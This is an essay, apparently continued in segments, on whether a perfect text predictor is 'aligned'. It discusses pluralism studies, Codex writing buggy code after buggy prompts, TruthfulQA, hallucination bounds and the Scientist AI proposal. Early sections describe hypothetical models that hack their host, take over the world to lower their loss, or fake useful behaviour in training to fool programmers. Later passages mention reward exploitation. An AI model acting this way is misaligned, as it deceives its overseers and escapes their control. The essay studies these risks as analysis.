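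Finnveden replied that the bad classifier is aligned but less competitive, meaning safe but worse at its job. He also had some sympathy with the view that it makes no sense to discuss such a system's alignment. His reply answers "yes" to the dilemma, which amounts to accepting non-hostility as the standard. Shah said he would be more comfortable calling an objective aligned at optimum if it also rewarded the system for doing what its designers built it to do.

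The "no" side seems weaker than Shah suggests, because an objective that could be improved may still be good enough for its purpose. Judging an objective by its purpose also makes sense of the mixed answer that Shah found unintelligible. For example, swapping the names for cats and dogs does no harm in a program that only sorts pictures into two piles, but a label that insults people is unacceptable in a photo album. The dilemma is much more damaging to the claim that optimality alone, without reference to a purpose, makes an objective aligned.

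### Harm that leaves the outputs unchanged

Another commenter on Hubinger's definition argued that almost no loss function could satisfy it. For any optimal model, there could be a second model that hacks the computer's operating system and then gives exactly the same outputs. The second model would have the same loss, so it would also be optimal, but it would not be trying to do what we want. The commenter made an exception for losses that depend on something besides the output, such as a penalty on the model's internal structure.

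Hubinger replied by counting every channel through which a model affects the world as one of its outputs. The hacking would then show up as a difference between the two models. But Shah pointed out in his exchange with Finnveden that if all channels are available, a model would get the lowest loss by taking over the world and then giving itself questions with known answers.

Finnveden avoids this by defining optimal performance as correctly predicting every word the model is asked to predict, rather than as having the lowest total loss over the history of the world. Suppose that a certain wrong answer adds 0.5 nats of loss but makes the next ten questions trivial, which reduces the loss on each by one nat. A system that minimised total loss would give the wrong answer, because doing so lowers the total by 9.5 nats, while a system that predicted each word as well as possible would give the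 right one. Finnveden argues that supervised training, where each answer is compared with a known correct one, produces the second kind of system, because every time the model gives the wrong answer, the update makes that answer less likely. Shah was inclined to agree for the simplest training methods, but thought the result could reverse if developers also ran an outer loop that tuned the training settings.

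The same definition also deals with a case Finnveden imagines, in which some string of text would drive the researchers who read it mad and make them hand over control of the world to GPT-3. A model that minimised total loss might output that string, but one that predicts each word correctly would do so only if the string were the right continuation.

The loss formula for the perfect predictor is already per-word in this sense, since it averages over contexts from a fixed process that the model's answers cannot change. But the definition doesn't cover side channels, which Finnveden deliberately ignores. A perfect predictor has no side channels as a mathematical function, but a program that computes the function runs on a machine with memory and perhaps a network connection. No condition on the program's predictions can rule out its using these as side channels, so someone has to secure the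 machine or inspect the program.

### Rejecting the split

Some researchers blame the terms themselves for these difficulties. Shah tested the terms by quizzing more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In one scenario, programmers train an AI to propose changes to software and correctly reward only the useful ones. After deployment, the AI forces people to spend their days approving useless changes. A second scenario adds that the AI was already planning this during training and proposed useful changes to fool the programmers. Most researchers called the first an outer failure and nearly all called the second an inner one, even though the second only adds detail to the first. Shah concluded that the terms can describe parts of a plan for building an aligned system but are a poor way to classify failures.

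Turner regards the loss only as a tool for shaping the network, and he considers it a "Wrong Question" whether GPT-3 should minimise its predictive loss over time. He quotes Quintin Pope, who notes that a user can easily prompt GPT-3 to pick hard examples for its own future training, which raises its prediction error.

A commenter on *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* would likewise drop the question and ask for a "training story" instead. This is Hubinger's term for an account of what sort of model the developers hope to get and why training should produce it. Hubinger has called it "our biggest mistake" to presume that we should build an aligned model by finding an aligned loss function and then training a model to optimise it.

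If these critics are right, we can infer little about existing language models from a perfect predictor being outer aligned. Researchers would have to study how training on human text shapes a network, regardless of what the loss would reward in the limit. Turner's other main objection, that an agent devoted to high scores will look for ways to trick whatever does the scoring, is weaker here. Treutlein observes that a language model in training is scored on existing text, which its predictions can't change.

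The verdicts on the perfect predictor itself differ by standard:

| Standard | Verdict on the perfect predictor |
|---|---|
| The loss ranks models as the designers do | Fails, unless the designers want only accurate prediction |
| Every optimal model is intent aligned | Unsettled for the predicting rule, since "trying" has no clear meaning there; fails if the goals of its characters count as its own |
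| The model is faithful to a distribution that is safe and useful for a stated purpose | Faithful by definition; safety and usefulness depend on the data, the prompt and the purpose |
| The optimal model is not hostile | Passes, if its predictions cannot affect what they predict and side channels are left out of account; its text can still be hostile where human text would be |

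## Matching the distribution of text versus serving the designers' intent

A model is *aligned to the distribution* if it matches the text, regardless of what anybody wants, though the phrase makes the model sound aligned. People call a thermometer that always shows the right temperature accurate rather than aligned, even though it does just what its maker intended. Whether a faithful predictor of human writing is more than accurate depends on whether its designers have good reason to want a faithful copy of that writing.

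### Reasons to want a faithful model

One attraction of matching the distribution of text is that developers can measure how well a model does it. Two companies need only agree on a corpus to compare their models by loss on held-out documents. Nobody has a comparable measure of intent alignment. Ouyang and colleagues relied on their contractors' rankings, and they concede that this aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not to "human values" more broadly.

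Building a faithful model of text also requires no theory of values. The developers of an assistant have to decide how it should answer a question about assisted dying, or leave that to the people who rank its answers. The developers of a predictor don't have to decide, because it only needs to reproduce what people have written on each side. *The Problem of Alignment* (Hristova, Magee and Soldatic, 2023) describes alignment as laying a normative structure over a statistical model. In one of its cases, ChatGPT edited fragments of James Joyce's *Ulysses* to remove language it treated as anomalous, which a perfect predictor of Joyce would keep.

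A more developed argument concerns the range of human opinion. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model could do justice to people who disagree. Under Overton pluralism, which takes its name from the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable ideas, the model sets out all the reasonable answers to a question. Under steerable pluralism, it adopts a particular perspective on request. Under *distributional pluralism*, it gives each answer as often as some reference population would. For a model $M$ and a population $G$, this means that for every prompt $x$ and answer $y$,

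$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x).$$

A model is distributionally pluralistic if its answers match the distribution of answers in a population, so that if 30% of people would answer "yes", 30% of the model's samples do too. A perfect predictor matches the distribution of a body of text in the same way. Sorensen and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training therefore pushes a model towards distributional pluralism, with internet users as the population. The later training that turns a base model into an assistant does not push towards this match, and they suggest that it can reduce distributional pluralism. They consider such pluralism useful for simulating populations, testing surveys before real people take them, and studying the internet as a cultural artefact.

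### How closely existing models match real populations

To test the suggestion, Sorensen and colleagues gave base models and their retrained versions multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. They compared the models' answers with those of real respondents using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. Retraining Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) as an assistant raised its distance from American respondents from 0.37 to 0.53, and retraining Gemma (7 billion) raised it from 0.36 to 0.52. In all three countries tested, every base model matched the respondents more closely than its retrained version did. GPT-3 was an exception on a separate personality test, though the researchers weren't sure that the version OpenAI then offered was a true base model.

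The base models were still a poor match for human respondents, differing more from Japanese and American respondents than those two groups differed from each other. Sorensen and colleagues measured a distance of 0.26 between the groups, and no base model came closer than 0.33 to either.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, separated two tasks that earlier work had often treated as one. In emulation, a model plays one survey respondent at a time, and the researchers add up many replies. In estimation, the model states what percentage of people would choose each option. They used 59 questions on economic opinions from a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and repeated them for the whole sample and for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. The table gives the average error as total variation distance, the share of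 answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the survey's.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, assistant | Estimation, base | Estimation, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were much better at emulation, and assistants were usually better at estimation. But assigning 25% to each of the four options would have given an error of 0.271, and the emulating base models did better than this even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it in 20 of 21 on a measure that counts a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller error. They also reproduced much of the pattern of disagreement between groups, though they shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. The assistants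 roughly doubled the differences, as if portraying stereotypes.

Part of the remaining error must come from imperfect prediction, and a perfect predictor would remove it. Another part may come from a difference between what people write and what they tell pollsters, which a perfect predictor would reproduce. The experiment can't separate the two. It also only covers models up to 32 billion parameters, because companies don't release the base versions of their strongest models.

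The estimation results weaken the argument from the range of opinion. Claude Opus 4.6, an assistant that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only on estimation, had the lowest error, at 0.142. Someone who wants to know how opinion divides can ask such a model for the percentages, and doesn't need a model that expresses each opinion a certain share of the time. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that assistants' apparent loss of diversity came largely from dropping unhelpful material and from combining, in one long response, information that a base model spreads over several. If so, much of the range survives in a different form. Some may still be lost, since Grief-Albert and colleagues cite later work in which assistants underrepresented the spread of views on open, subjective questions.

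### A corpus is not a constituency

Distributional pluralism requires a population to match, and Sorensen and colleagues ask which one a general model such as ChatGPT should use. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this choice the "human reference" and says every claim of pluralistic alignment should state it, whether it is a whole population, a country or a smaller group. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human answers, does this by separating 7,167 cases about each survey's pooled participants from cases about groups defined by traits such as age or country. A training corpus also has a reference population, though nobody chose it for that purpose. It consists of the people who wrote the pages, weighted by how much they wrote.

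That weighting can make a small minority look like a large majority. Suppose 1,000 people live along a new bus lane. Fifty of them hate it and post ten comments each, while the other 950 quite like it and one in ten of them posts a single comment. The town's website then has 500 hostile comments and 95 friendly ones. A perfect predictor of the site will produce hostile comments 84% of the time, although 95% of the residents are in favour. The cross-entropy argument gives the right proportions only if the texts are a fair sample of the people.

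Writers also have no common intent for a model to serve. A corpus contains a shop's praise of a mattress and a buyer's complaint about it, and no continuation serves both writers. Sampling from a perfect predictor is like picking someone at random from everyone who might have written the opening and having that person finish the text, so the result reflects one writer's intent rather than a compromise between them.

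The frequency of a sentence does not show how many people endorse it. "The Earth is flat" occurs in jokes, in novels and in articles that refute it. People also leave out what they take for granted. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, cite a finding that language models are biased towards calling bananas green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Even if every sentence in a corpus were sincere and true, its frequencies could still misrepresent the usual colour of bananas. When writers sincerely believe something false, a model that accurately predicts their text repeats the error, which researchers call an imitative falsehood.

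Even a perfect record of endorsement would show only what people approve of. Wagner and Abend link the gap between what people say and what is correct to David Hume's "is-ought problem", the difficulty of deriving a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. A designer can decide that a model should follow majority opinion, but that decision is a value judgement that doesn't come from the data.

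### Rare harm at scale

Sorensen and colleagues warn that under distributional pluralism, a model expresses a harmful opinion in proportion to how many people hold it. Rare harms also matter when a model answers enough requests. If one continuation in 10,000 gives the reader dangerous advice, a million samples will contain about 100 cases. A person who makes twenty requests has a 0.2% chance of seeing at least one case, and a developer who reads 1,000 samples before release has a 90% chance of finding none.

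The training objective penalizes a model for making such passages rarer than they are in human text. Suppose a second model produces the dangerous advice only once in a million continuations and is otherwise as accurate as the first. Its expected loss is higher by about 0.0004 nats per continuation, so it is a worse predictor. The designers of a public assistant would still choose it without hesitation, because it removes 99 of every 100 cases of dangerous advice.

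Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the answers to a range of reasonable ones, as in Overton pluralism. That would help, but somebody would have to decide which answers are reasonable, and the restricted model would no longer match the population. It would therefore lose two of the advantages claimed for faithfulness, needing no theory of values and keeping every view. A carefully chosen prompt might lower the rate of harm without changing the model, but only to the extent that the opening of a text reveals its writer's intentions.

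### Estimating a distribution and giving a good response

Harm aside, the most faithful probabilities are often the wrong ones for answering a question. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a biased coin. To put numbers on their example, suppose that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and that writers mention heads in 80% of their reports because "heads" comes to mind more easily. Three people could then want three different probabilities of "heads" from a model:

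| What the person wants | Ideal probability of "heads" |
|---|---|
| A typical report, as people write them | 80% |
| The coin's actual chances | 70% |
| The best guess about an unseen toss | 100% |

No single set of probabilities can serve all three people. The top row is what Wagner and Abend call distribution estimation, the task base models are trained on. The middle row is target distribution estimation, where the data come from one distribution and the user cares about another. The bottom row is response prediction, where a system that always guesses heads is right 70% of the time, while one that guesses by sampling from the reports is right 62% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3$).

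Wagner and Abend's main example against distributional pluralism is the question "Is Earth flat or round?" One model answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% of the time and "I'm not sure" 10% of the time, which roughly follows a survey of American adults. Another always replies that most people think the Earth is round, that the scientific evidence supports them, and that some people nevertheless believe it is flat. The first model represents an average person better, but about one user in ten will get the answer that the Earth is flat, possibly stated with complete confidence. Wagner and Abend object that a distributionally pluralistic model can give users any position in this way unless someone has ruled it out.

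The objection rules out using such a model as a reference work, but Sorensen and colleagues don't propose that use. They say randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and that distributional pluralism may be unwelcome in customer support, for example. The two papers disagree more about how often such a model is desirable than about what it would do.

A perfect predictor can also give good answers, depending on what kind of text the prompt calls for. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", it gives "are" a probability that matches how often people write "are" next. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the expected text is an answer, and a competent person would answer "are" nearly every time. Wagner and Abend conclude that a question can make a model nearly certain because answers to such questions are nearly all the same in the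 data. A faithful predictor of rational guessers would therefore always guess heads. But as they also note, real people add some randomness even when they are trying to guess correctly, and a perfect predictor would reproduce that too.

### What intent alignment demands

Intent alignment requires a model to do what its user wants, and Ouyang and colleagues criticized the prediction objective for falling short of this. Their comparisons give some idea of how much this mattered for GPT-3. Contractors preferred the retrained model to the original of the same size 85% of the time. When the researchers gave the original a prompt with worked examples of following instructions, the figure fell to 71%, so most of the preference remained.

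A year earlier, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had made the complaint testable in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They studied Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub. They thought it was unclear to what extent such a model has intentions, so they gave sufficient conditions for *intent misalignment* that don't require any. A model is intent misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of both outputting A and distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. The capability requirement excludes models that are merely incompetent, but it counts latent abilities, such as those that a different prompt or a little extra training would bring out.

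The researchers then tested what Codex did with buggy code, using 158 short programming problems, each with a description of the function to write and a set of automatic checks. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. Before each problem, they placed three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or none. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

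Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The instruction helped only a little. Even with no examples in the prompt, Codex wrote worse code than it did after correct examples, which showed that it could do better. Chen and colleagues concluded that they had found misalignment and expected it to get worse with scale. Buggy prompts might also have lowered the model's performance by being unlike its training data, but they thought this effect was probably small, because GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs.

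Later tests with bugs in the prompt found similar effects, but the explanation is less clear. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the flaw inside the unfinished function the model had to complete. The share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 41.1–54.9%, depending on the model, to 0.5–3.1%. Models given no partial code did better, solving 3.9–9.3%. The paper conjectures that the models overlooked small changes in the code or fell back on common patterns. Overlooking a change would count as incompetence rather than misalignment under the 2021 definition.

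Memorization may also play a part. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on places in real programs where programmers had once made a mistake, and found that the models were about as likely to produce buggy completions as correct ones. Of the bugs they produced, 44.44% were identical to the original bug. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) looked for single-line bugs from Java projects, and their repairs, in a public collection of code that made up part or all of the code in the models' training data. For 67% of the pairs, neither version was there. When only one version was there, it was more often the repair, yet the models reproduced the buggy lines far more often than the repairs.

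This result doesn't show that the models depart from the frequencies in their data. The search checked only whether a line was present, not how many copies there were, and a bug can spread to many copies of a project before anyone repairs it. Some of the researchers' measures of probability also consistently favoured the repaired line. More importantly, none of these experiments compared a model's rate of bugs with programmers' rate after the same opening. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the bad code came from faithful prediction and how much from poor prediction.

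The Codex result is also a poor guide to current products, which have had much more training beyond prediction. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) finds that among recent models, including the strongest of October 2026, the more capable ones write cleaner and safer code by default. But on one set of tasks in whole software projects, every leading model tested produced working code more often than secure code, by 38 to 44 percentage points.

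Applying the 2021 definition to a perfect predictor requires no experiment. Suppose the prompt is the pupil's homework, in which every sum omits the carried digit, and the user wants the correct value of 39 + 14. The predictor favours 43, although it would give 53 after a page of correct sums. It is misaligned if the prompt makes clear that the user wants the right answer but people who write such prompts still tend to continue with the wrong one. If the prompt doesn't show what the user wants, the definition doesn't apply, because no system could tell.

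Under this definition, a more capable predictor is more misaligned, because there are more good answers it could give but doesn't. That fits the trend Chen and colleagues observed with model size. The definition identifies unhelpfulness very well, but it doesn't measure hostility, so it also counts a system as misaligned if it has no intent to harm anyone and merely leaves most of its ability unused.

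### When the designers want only a model of the text

Some designers want exactly what the prediction objective rewards. For example, a company that builds filters for fraudulent email might train a predictor on real examples to generate test messages that are just as convincing. A predictor that softened the messages or refused to write them would be misaligned by Chen and colleagues' definition, because the user would have preferred the convincing ones.

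Such designers get what they intended only if they wanted the text as collected, rather than what it is supposed to represent. A political scientist who trains a predictor on comments about the bus lane gets an exact model of the comments but a very bad model of the residents. Time causes a similar problem. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that their survey dates from 2019 while the models' training data run to 2024 or 2025, so it is unclear whether a model gives the opinions of one period or a mixture. Given an undated prompt, a perfect predictor would produce a mixture, weighted by how much people wrote in each year.

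The designers' intent also depends on how the predictor is used. If the email company's predictor is later used to answer customers on a bank's website, it may continue a worried customer's message by asking for their password, as a scammer would.

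## Errors and false beliefs in the text

Some false statements in human writing are deliberate, such as a scammer's, but most are there because the writer believed them. A perfect predictor repeats these mistakes as often as people make them. It can also produce false statements that nobody ever believed, because it often has to predict facts that the writer knows but the text so far doesn't reveal.

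### False answers that the objective rewards

GPT-3 once multiplied 1241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. It also said that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) attributes these errors to different causes. GPT-3 got the product wrong because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text, and a better predictor would make fewer such errors. The arthritis answer is an imitative falsehood, a false answer that has a high probability in the training text.

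Better prediction can make imitative falsehoods more common. Suppose that 40% of the people who answer the knuckle question online say that cracking causes arthritis, while a small model says so only 10% of the time because most of its replies are too vague to be false. Moving from 10% to 40% lowers the model's expected loss by about 0.31 nats, so training raises its rate of false answers. A model that started at 60% would become more truthful for the same reason. Both models have the lowest loss at 40%, just as the best predictor in the Canberra example matched the writers' error rate.

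### TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues built a test of 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently got right. This left 437 questions. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without trying them on the model first.

An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The researchers therefore also scored whether each answer was informative. For comparison, one person answered 250 of the questions, with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each.

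| | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |
| Best model (largest GPT-3, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness) | 58% | 21% | 42% |

Changing the prompt affected how often GPT-3 was truthful but had little effect on how often it was both truthful and informative. The encouraging prompt seems mostly to have replaced false answers with evasive ones.

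Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only that you smash a mirror, whereas the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Small models thus did better partly by saying less. This can't fully explain the result, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, though no model did significantly better than guessing on that version.

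Lin and colleagues selected many of the questions because GPT-3 answered them wrong, and odd wording might have caused some of those errors. But the GPT-Neo/J models, which played no part in the selection, showed the same trend. Rewording the questions barely changed the scores, and when the researchers changed one to three words to turn questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than small ones. They conclude that imitative falsehoods account for a substantial portion of the false answers, but concede that weaknesses related to the meaning of the questions are harder to rule out.

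The scores can't show how close the models came to perfect prediction, because nobody counted how often people write each false answer. The models also always gave their most probable answer, so an error that only a minority of writers make would not appear, as in the Canberra example. The human score is also a special case, because few web pages record the answers of someone looking up each fact. A perfect predictor would presumably also score about 94% if its prompt clearly introduced this participant's answers.

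The finding about size covers base models released between 2019 and 2021 and a few related models. Models released soon afterwards, including the GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues retrained, did better but still scored far below humans. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) reports that the training that follows prediction reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A high score from a 2026 model would be hard to interpret, because the questions and reference answers have been public for five years and the model may have trained on them.

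Invented details have been more persistent. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different, incorrect title and year. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for his birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

### How a predictor invents details

Academic writers nearly always have a real paper in mind when they cite one, so they often follow a claim with a name, a year and a title, and hardly ever admit that they can't remember the source. A network that has learned this style but not the particular reference will spread its probability over plausible names and titles. Sampling then picks one, and the text presents it as confidently as a real citation. Some lawyers were fined $5,000 after submitting cases that a language model had invented and that they had believed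 were genuine.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, describes the general problem in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a model to maximise the probability of what human experts did, and prompting a language model to act like a person is a version of it. Let $h$ stand for something the expert knew but the model has no access to. The probability of the expert's next words $x$ is then

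$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Sampling from $P(x)$ gives the same results as first guessing $h$ and then writing as someone who had observed it. Gao worries mainly that this fails silently, since nothing in the output marks the guess. The same problem affects requests for information. An expert who knows the background asks few questions, so a model that copies the expert will also ask few, even if it lacks the background.

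A perfect predictor also makes up missing facts when they vary from one document to the next. Suppose a nurse's note breaks off after "Blood pressure this morning:". The nurse would have read the number off a monitor, but the earlier text doesn't contain it. The predictor gives each reading the probability that a nurse would write it after such a note. If a hospital samples from the predictor to complete a real patient's record, the record will contain a reading that nobody took. The objective also penalizes leaving the reading out. If nurses never write "not recorded" here, a model that puts half its probability on those words has a loss 0.69 nats higher than the perfect predictor's.

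The probabilities show the uncertainty because they are spread across many possible readings, each with a small share. Sampling one reading and treating it as a report is misleading. Inspecting the probabilities would not expose an imitative falsehood, however, because a popular false answer can have a high probability.

### Sampled text as evidence about the writer

Once the program has drawn a reading, it adds the number to the note, and the model predicts the next words as if the nurse had written it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to explain why this goes wrong. One box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert's games correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

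Now the model plays without being able to see where the prize is. It picks a box at random, since the expert opened each equally often. It then treats its own pick as the expert's and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. To correct this, Ortega and colleagues treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning events that have consequences but carry no information about what was already the case. Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what happens next. The two ways of updating are

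$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The second leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the evidence that the choice would have provided if an informed expert had made it.

A longer game used five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the simulated expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator begins with a 20% probability that any given machine is the best. If it picks machine 3 and counts this as the expert's choice, it raises the probability that machine 3 is best to 60% before seeing a result. If the machine then pays nothing, the probability falls to 33%, still above the initial 20%. The correct figure is 8%. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, this imitator mostly played a wrong machine.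 When it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

Something similar can happen in an essay. An invented citation makes the writer look well read, which makes further precise claims more probable, so the predictor generates them. Ortega and colleagues note that when the expert has information the model can't see, neither a more powerful model nor more data removes this bias. The bias is small when other evidence reveals the hidden fact, such as when the monitor's output appears earlier in the patient's record.

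The perfect predictor's probabilities are correct for notes written entirely by nurses, so whole notes sampled from it will appear in the right proportions. That is enough for someone who only wants realistic examples. The probabilities mislead when sampled words are treated as a real nurse's observations. Ortega and colleagues show how to train against this by having an expert say what they would have done at each point the model reaches. Recorded text doesn't contain those answers, and the paper calls learning from recordings alone an open problem.

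### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, it rains on 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain conditions a calibrated model will make up facts even if its training text contains no errors. Their result applies to arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, but not to arithmetic, where a reader can work out the answer from rules.

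They assume that the $n$ training documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that each states at most one such fact, and that everything stated is true. False candidates must far outnumber true ones, and after training no unseen candidate may look likelier than another. The model writes without a prompt. Let $M$ be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by $n$, and let $|F|$ and $|H|$ be the numbers of true and false candidates. With a probability of at least 99%,

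$$\text{rate of invented facts} \;\ge\; M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Facts that appear only once matter because their share of the sample estimates the chance that the next document will state a new fact. About that share of a calibrated model's output must therefore be new statements. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all the candidates are false. Suppose there are a million documents, half of them state a fact that appears nowhere else, and there are a million false candidates for every true one. A perfectly calibrated model will then produce made-up facts at least 49% of the time. A model that only repeats its corpus produces none, but it is badly calibrated because it assigns no probability to new facts.

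Kalai and Vempala point out that this doesn't explain invented citations. Most publications appear in many places, so few would occur only once in a large corpus. Models that make up references must have some other weakness, such as too little capacity to store them all.

The 2025 paper extends the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It compares writing with the easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements to be sorted come from the error-free training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. With $|V|$ for the number of valid statements and $\delta$ for a measure of miscalibration, the version without prompts is

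$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta.$$

For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is below 1%. A model that sorts 20% of the statements wrongly must therefore make errors in at least 39% minus $\delta$ of what it writes. Cross-entropy training keeps $\delta$ small, because otherwise rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

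These bounds apply to models that learn from a limited sample. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that exactly matched an error-free distribution would make no errors, but learning that distribution would take a prohibitive amount of data. The Kalai–Vempala framework also counts anything the document distribution can produce as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it states something absent from Wikipedia (*Innovation*, 2026). By this definition, a perfect predictor of the web can't hallucinate, even when it writes that the Earth is flat, because that claim appears on the web.

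Whether a perfect predictor gets rare facts right depends on how one defines the process it has to match. If the process is what people in this world write, the predictor gives a stranger's birthday correctly whenever the people writing about that stranger do. Under Finnveden's definition, the target averages over all the histories that could have produced the training data. If the data never mention the birthday, it differs between those histories, so the best prediction spreads over the whole year. The 2025 theorem does not cover the blood pressure reading, because it excludes errors that depend on context missing from the prompt.

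| Falsehood | Why a trained model produces it | Whether a perfect predictor produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong product of two numbers | It has not learned multiplication | Only as often as people do |
| Common misconception | People write it | As often as people do |
| Wrong birthday for an obscure person | The corpus does not settle the date | Depends on the definition of the process |
| Invented blood pressure reading | The writer saw a number that the prompt lacks | Yes, if a program samples an answer |

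### Misalignment or honest mistakes

Lin and colleagues regard imitative falsehoods as a mismatch between the training objective and what users want. The definition of intent misalignment that Chen and colleagues used for Codex supports this view when the prompt makes clear that the user wants the truth. This is because a perfect predictor could answer the knuckle question correctly, and would do so on a page from a medical reference work. The invented reading is a less obvious case because no system could supply the right number, but the predictor could have continued with "not recorded", which the hospital would have preferred.

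However, a perfect predictor cannot steer these errors towards a goal. The errors fit Hubinger's idea of a benign failure quite well, at least when the predictor copies them from people who meant to help.

These errors can be hard to catch even though there is no motive behind them. Imitative falsehoods follow popular belief, so a second sample may agree with the first, and a reader who shares the belief has no reason to check. Invented facts are easier to catch because asking again in a fresh session will often produce a different answer, as it did with Kalai's birthday. Asking again in the same conversation is a weaker test, since the first answer is now part of the text the model predicts from.

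Gao is more concerned about predictors used as parts of larger systems. A component that inserts false assumptions without flagging them could corrupt a long chain of reasoning, and he expects the problem to persist in superhuman models because the objective stays the same. The plan to have a predictor write research papers has this problem. A perfect predictor asked for a report on a forty-patient trial that never took place would invent plausible data for all forty patients. I think this is a failure of outer alignment for anyone who relies on the text as information, even though the system is not hostile.

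Later training can help, but only if it rewards admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. They suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Gao agrees that reinforcement learning can reward calibration, but warns that a model may also learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

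### Predicting what is true

A more radical remedy is to change what the system predicts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains what people write instead of imitating it. One part generates theories that could explain the data. Another answers questions by using these theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen.

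Such a system would treat a comment that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis as evidence that somebody wrote the comment. A theory in which many people are mistaken about joints could explain both the comments and the medical studies that contradict them, and the system would then give the claim itself a low probability. If asked for the missing blood pressure, it would report a range of possible values with their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say that the training objective has a single best solution and that more computing power brings the system closer to it.

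One objection is that the training data don't reliably mark which statements are true. Two theories might predict every comment and study about knuckle cracking equally well, even if one has a variable for whether it harms joints and the other has a variable for what doctors would write about it. The data can't determine which variable to consult. The example of the camera and the stolen diamond raises the same problem. People could label statements as true or false, but the system might then learn to predict the labellers, including their mistakes. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be fairly interpretable, like those of human science, which would help people find the right variable. That seems reasonable for knuckle cracking but much less certain for subjects that no human understands.

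Text is also a better-specified target than truth. Anyone can check which word came next on a page, but experts may disagree for years about whether a claim is true. People would still have to decide which questions to ask a system that made only true statements, and it could still mislead them by choosing which statements to make, or tell them uninteresting facts that were easy to get right.

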